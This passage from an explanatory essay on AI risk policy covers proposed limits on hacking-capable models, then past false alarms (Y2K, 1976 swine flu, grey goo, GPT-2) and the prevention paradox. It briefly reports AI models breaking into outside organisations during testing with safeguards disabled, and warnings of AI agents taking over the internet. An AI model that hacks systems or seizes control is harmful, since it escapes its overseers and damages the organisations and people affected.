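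Ball also wanted the government to act, but he worried that an overreaction could do more damage than doing too little. His main reason was that a software company that learns of a flaw has good reason to fix it, while a government may keep the flaw secret so that its spies can use it. Officials with sole control over models like Mythos Preview could therefore leave everyone's software less secure. They could also use their power against companies they disliked.

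Ball proposes instead a published threshold for hacking ability that never falls below the level of the best open-weight model. Holding back a closed model makes little sense if people can download an equally capable one. If an open-weight model could have reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, the government could not have used them to justify the June restrictions under this rule. In the longer run, Ball wants private organisations, licensed and supervised by the government, to check developers' safety claims. He discloses his affiliation with a group that promotes such bodies. The bodies would reduce the government's power over individual releases, but someone would have to stop them from competing for customers by being lenient.

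Ball's threshold also does nothing to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability. If one did, the threshold would rise to match that model, and every other developer could then release one just as capable. The rule does prevent restrictions on closed models that would be pointless once an equally capable open model is available.

Mythos Preview shows that a forecast danger can become real faster than a legislature can act, but a single case cannot show how often forecasts come true or how often warnings lead to action. This case was fortunate in several ways. The first company known to have the capability announced it and limited access. Defenders could also use the capability, so large companies had a reason to help. And programmers can repair a software flaw in days once they know about it. A model that could guide a novice through making a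 pathogen would be far less useful to defenders, and developing a new vaccine takes much longer than updating software. If the first such model were released with open weights, there would be no months of restricted access in which to prepare.

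## False alarms and harm averted

The forecast that AI would find and exploit software flaws came true, but many feared dangers do not appear when expected. In such cases, the forecast may have been wrong, which is a reason to distrust similar ones; people may have prevented the harm, which is a reason to repeat what they did; or the danger may be late, which is a reason to keep preparing. People tend to choose the explanation that fits what they said beforehand.

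In policy debates, the prevention paradox is that a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. According to WordDisk's *Prevention paradox*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the name for a different puzzle in 1981, and the newer meaning spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as predictions of a disaster that did not happen. It did not happen partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible.

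Suppose officials think a danger is as likely as not to be real. A real danger would cause visible harm nine times in ten if officials did nothing, but only one time in ten if they acted. If they act and no harm follows, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 47%. If they do nothing and no harm follows, it falls to 9%. The absence of harm after a large response is therefore very weak evidence about whether the danger was real. The paradox also makes it harder to criticize people who wasted money, because they too can say that the precautions worked.

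Four past alarms show how much we can learn from other evidence. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives the worldwide cost of the year 2000 repairs. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives the cost of the swine flu programme, and Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* gives the number of nerve disorders.

| Alarm | What people feared | What they did | Cost | What happened |
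|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 computer fault | Simultaneous failure of power, banking and transport | Checked and repaired software worldwide | $300 billion to $500 billion | Hundreds of reported faults, mostly minor |
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic like that of 1918 | Vaccinated 45 million Americans | $137 million, and about 450 cases of a rare nerve disorder | No pandemic |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Tiny machines that consume the living world | Held a scientific review | Little beyond the review | Nobody has built one |
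| GPT-2, 2019 | Mass-produced fake news and spam | Released the model in stages over nine months | Delayed access for researchers | No strong evidence of misuse during the release |

### The year 2000 computer fault

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers could test for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and its computers shut the reactor down.

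Thomas, who ran year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years, also describes a related accident on the last day of 1996, when a control program at an aluminium plant miscounted the days in a leap year and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the accident in time and overrode the program by hand. Some faults survived the year 2000 repairs. In 2000, a program used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

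The fault was therefore real, but some forecasts exaggerated it. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that tests a year later put the figure at 0.001%, so the early estimate was at least 2,000 times too high.

Places that prepared little also did better than expected. In September 1999 the US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February. None of these countries suffered serious disruption. Quiggin (2004) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and that organisations should have waited and fixed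 faults as they appeared, except in a few critical systems.

Italy is an imperfect comparison because it still spent an estimated $2.5 billion in 1999, half as much per telephone line as the United States. Late starters also paid less for the same work, because better tools eventually cut the cost of repairs from $1–$2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. The Senate committee adds that 32 countries hid their problems, reporting no incidents to the international coordination centre although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

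Quiggin replies that if late, cheap repairs were good enough for Italy, Australia should have done the same. This is a strong objection to much of the spending, but somebody had to pay for the tools that made late repairs cheap, and a country that waited could not be sure the tools would be ready in time.

Anderson (1999) reports in *The Millennium Bug* that the University of Cambridge surveyed more than 100 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran everything from hotels to particle accelerators. The university found faults, but none that would have seriously disrupted its work even if staff had ignored them until January 2000. This suggests that small organisations could mostly have waited until then to make repairs, whereas the tests on reactors and factories show that some large systems needed repair beforehand.

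Nobody knows how much of the Y2K money went to each kind of system. An expert quoted in Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* guesses that 80% to 90% of the spending was well aimed, but he had worked on the preparations himself. The Senate committee called the spending justified without weighing costs against benefits. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years later, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

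### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, scientists identified a swine flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. As many as 500 people at the base caught it, 13 fell ill and one soldier died. President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

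Vaccination cannot be the reason no pandemic came. By March, months before the first injection, health officials had looked for the virus outside Fort Dix and found no human outbreak. About four in five Americans were never vaccinated, and the virus did not spread among them.

The experts' forecast was not necessarily wrong. Most members of the committee that recommended the programme privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review written for the US health secretary. By those estimates, a pandemic was unlikely. Their mistake was to keep the figures to themselves, so nobody else could challenge the figures or work out what action they justified. The committee also never decided what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, although one member, Russell Alexander, raised the idea.

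Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control at the time, and his colleague Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Officials feared that flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have taken about 44 weeks to reach 200 million, which gives this fear some support. But storing the vaccine would have avoided the side effects, and an outbreak would probably have made both officials and the public move faster. In hindsight, making the vaccine therefore looks like a better decision than injecting it before the virus had spread.

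A swine-origin flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, but it was a different strain. In 1973, two doctors had predicted that a swine-like virus would return to humans between about 1985 and 1991. If they hadn't given dates, their supporters could have counted the 2009 pandemic as a correct prediction.

### Nanomachines and GPT-2

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. If they escaped and kept multiplying, they might consume all living things, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear and urged scientists to give up such research. The British government then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable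 future. The two academies were more concerned about tiny particles that companies were already putting in consumer products, and recommended safety assessments for them.

More than 20 years after Joy's warning about grey goo, nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine. Governments did not ban the research, so precautions do not explain this. The original warnings gave no date, so we cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or the danger is very late. It is more useful to check whether anyone has taken the steps that would have to come first. Chemists could already make some of the parts of mirror bacteria when biologists warned about them, whereas Joy could point to no comparable progress towards grey goo.

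OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei worked there. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, which had less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. It released the others in May, August and November, while it and outside researchers studied possible misuse. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

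The restriction does not explain much of the lack of abuse. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of abuse followed. The staged release was an easy precaution, and the forecast behind it was roughly right about the misuse but several years early. In 2024 OpenAI reported that propagandists linked to Russia, China and Iran were using its newer models, though apparently without reaching many more people.

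### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct way to tell a false alarm from averted harm is to compare places that took precautions with places that did not. This works best when the places had similar systems and those that did nothing did not benefit from precautions elsewhere. In AI, open-weight models can serve as the comparison. If one is as capable as a closed model with strict safeguards, and people use it widely for a year without causing the feared harm, the safeguards were probably unnecessary at that level of ability. The method does not work for a pandemic, which would spread to every country whatever precautions each had taken.

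Near misses offer another test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity...*, notes that people had disabled some safeguards in these cases. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave in ordinary use.

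A lack of near misses is also evidence about a risk. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of year 2000 failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle later dates. Quiggin argues that because no critical system had failed by the end of that year, the best estimate for 2000 was that none would. This slightly overstates the evidence, which was strong against a general collapse but weak against one or two serious failures. If ten critical failures had been coming, each with a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about 1%. If only two had been coming, it would have been 42%.

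Predictions are most useful when they are written down with dates and probabilities. In July 1998, Anderson told Cambridge there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, and a 60% chance of indirect damage from business failures overseas. He gave a 20% chance of no measurable damage, which is roughly what happened. That does not make him a bad forecaster, but his probabilities show that he went wrong mainly by expecting trouble from abroad.

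In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If nothing has happened by September 2027, he and his critics could disagree about whether the safeguards worked or the warning was wrong. He could avoid this dispute by stating now what he expects such agents to be able to do in a sealed test network, with the safeguards off, by that date. Independent testers could then check the forecast even if the safeguards had worked.

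### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious harm from false alarms is lost trust. In March 1976, some CDC staff already expected accusations of "crying wolf" if the pandemic did not come. Discover describes an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination, although the programme doubled the vaccination rate among people at high risk. Tornado warnings provide better evidence because they are so common. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Warnings about AI are rarer and more varied, so the effect may be different.

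Even a successful response can damage trust because of the prevention paradox. Thomas considers the year 2000 repairs a success but complains that people now cite them as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

Alarm can also do harm directly. Before 2000, one British medical practice began prescribing 90 days' supply instead of 30 to most of its patients who depended on medicines to stay alive. Anderson feared that supplies would run out if every practice did the same. That shortage never came. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury advised before 2000 that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

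Rules written in a panic may stay in force after the reason for them has gone. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. The four historical cases give little support to the fear that such rules become permanent. The Senate's Y2K committee closed on 29 February 2000 (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*), the vaccination programme lasted about a year, and OpenAI lifted its restrictions after nine months. But each of these measures had a natural end, such as a date or a flu season. AI laws have none unless legislators write one in, which is a good argument for expiry dates.

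False alarms also persist because the incentives are lopsided. In 1999, an official who advised waiting would have received little credit for being right and heavy blame, perhaps even a lawsuit, if a system had failed. An official who had everything checked could credit a quiet New Year to the checks. Quiggin suggests formally assigning someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did before declaring saints. Thomas reports that some suppliers also exploited the fear by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

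### Whether warnings serve the AI industry

Critics suspect AI companies of a similar motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect* magazine, Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In Ball's account, the companies present their technology as so powerful that only they can understand it, and journalists then treat them as the authorities on its dangers. Ball was responding to the news that Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, had left Anthropic with a public warning. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball was dismayed that reporters asked so little about where such claims came from.

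Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support and little discussion of the power of large technology companies. They ask whether such risks are "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the harms people already suffer. This is a fair criticism of the papers they read, but their search ended in September 2024, before most of the test results and incidents that now support the warnings. They also searched only two academic databases, and much of the technical work appears elsewhere.

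Companies can gain from alarm, both through the regulatory capture that Sacks alleged in Amodei's case and through free advertising of how powerful their products are. OpenAI received far more publicity for withholding GPT-2 than an ordinary release would have brought. But the fear arose long before anyone had such a product to sell. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. Some of those giving warnings have also acted against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

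A company's financial interest is a good reason to discount its unsupported warnings, because it might issue them even if the danger weren't real. That reason doesn't apply to evidence that other people can check. Consultants exaggerated the year 2000 fault and profited from it, but the Swedish reactor still shut down when its operators changed the date. In 2026, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute supported much of what Anthropic had said about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. No test yet supports a figure such as Hubinger's 10%, so accepting it depends much more on trusting the person who gives it. Legislators who distrust AI companies therefore have an especially strong reason to fund independent testing.
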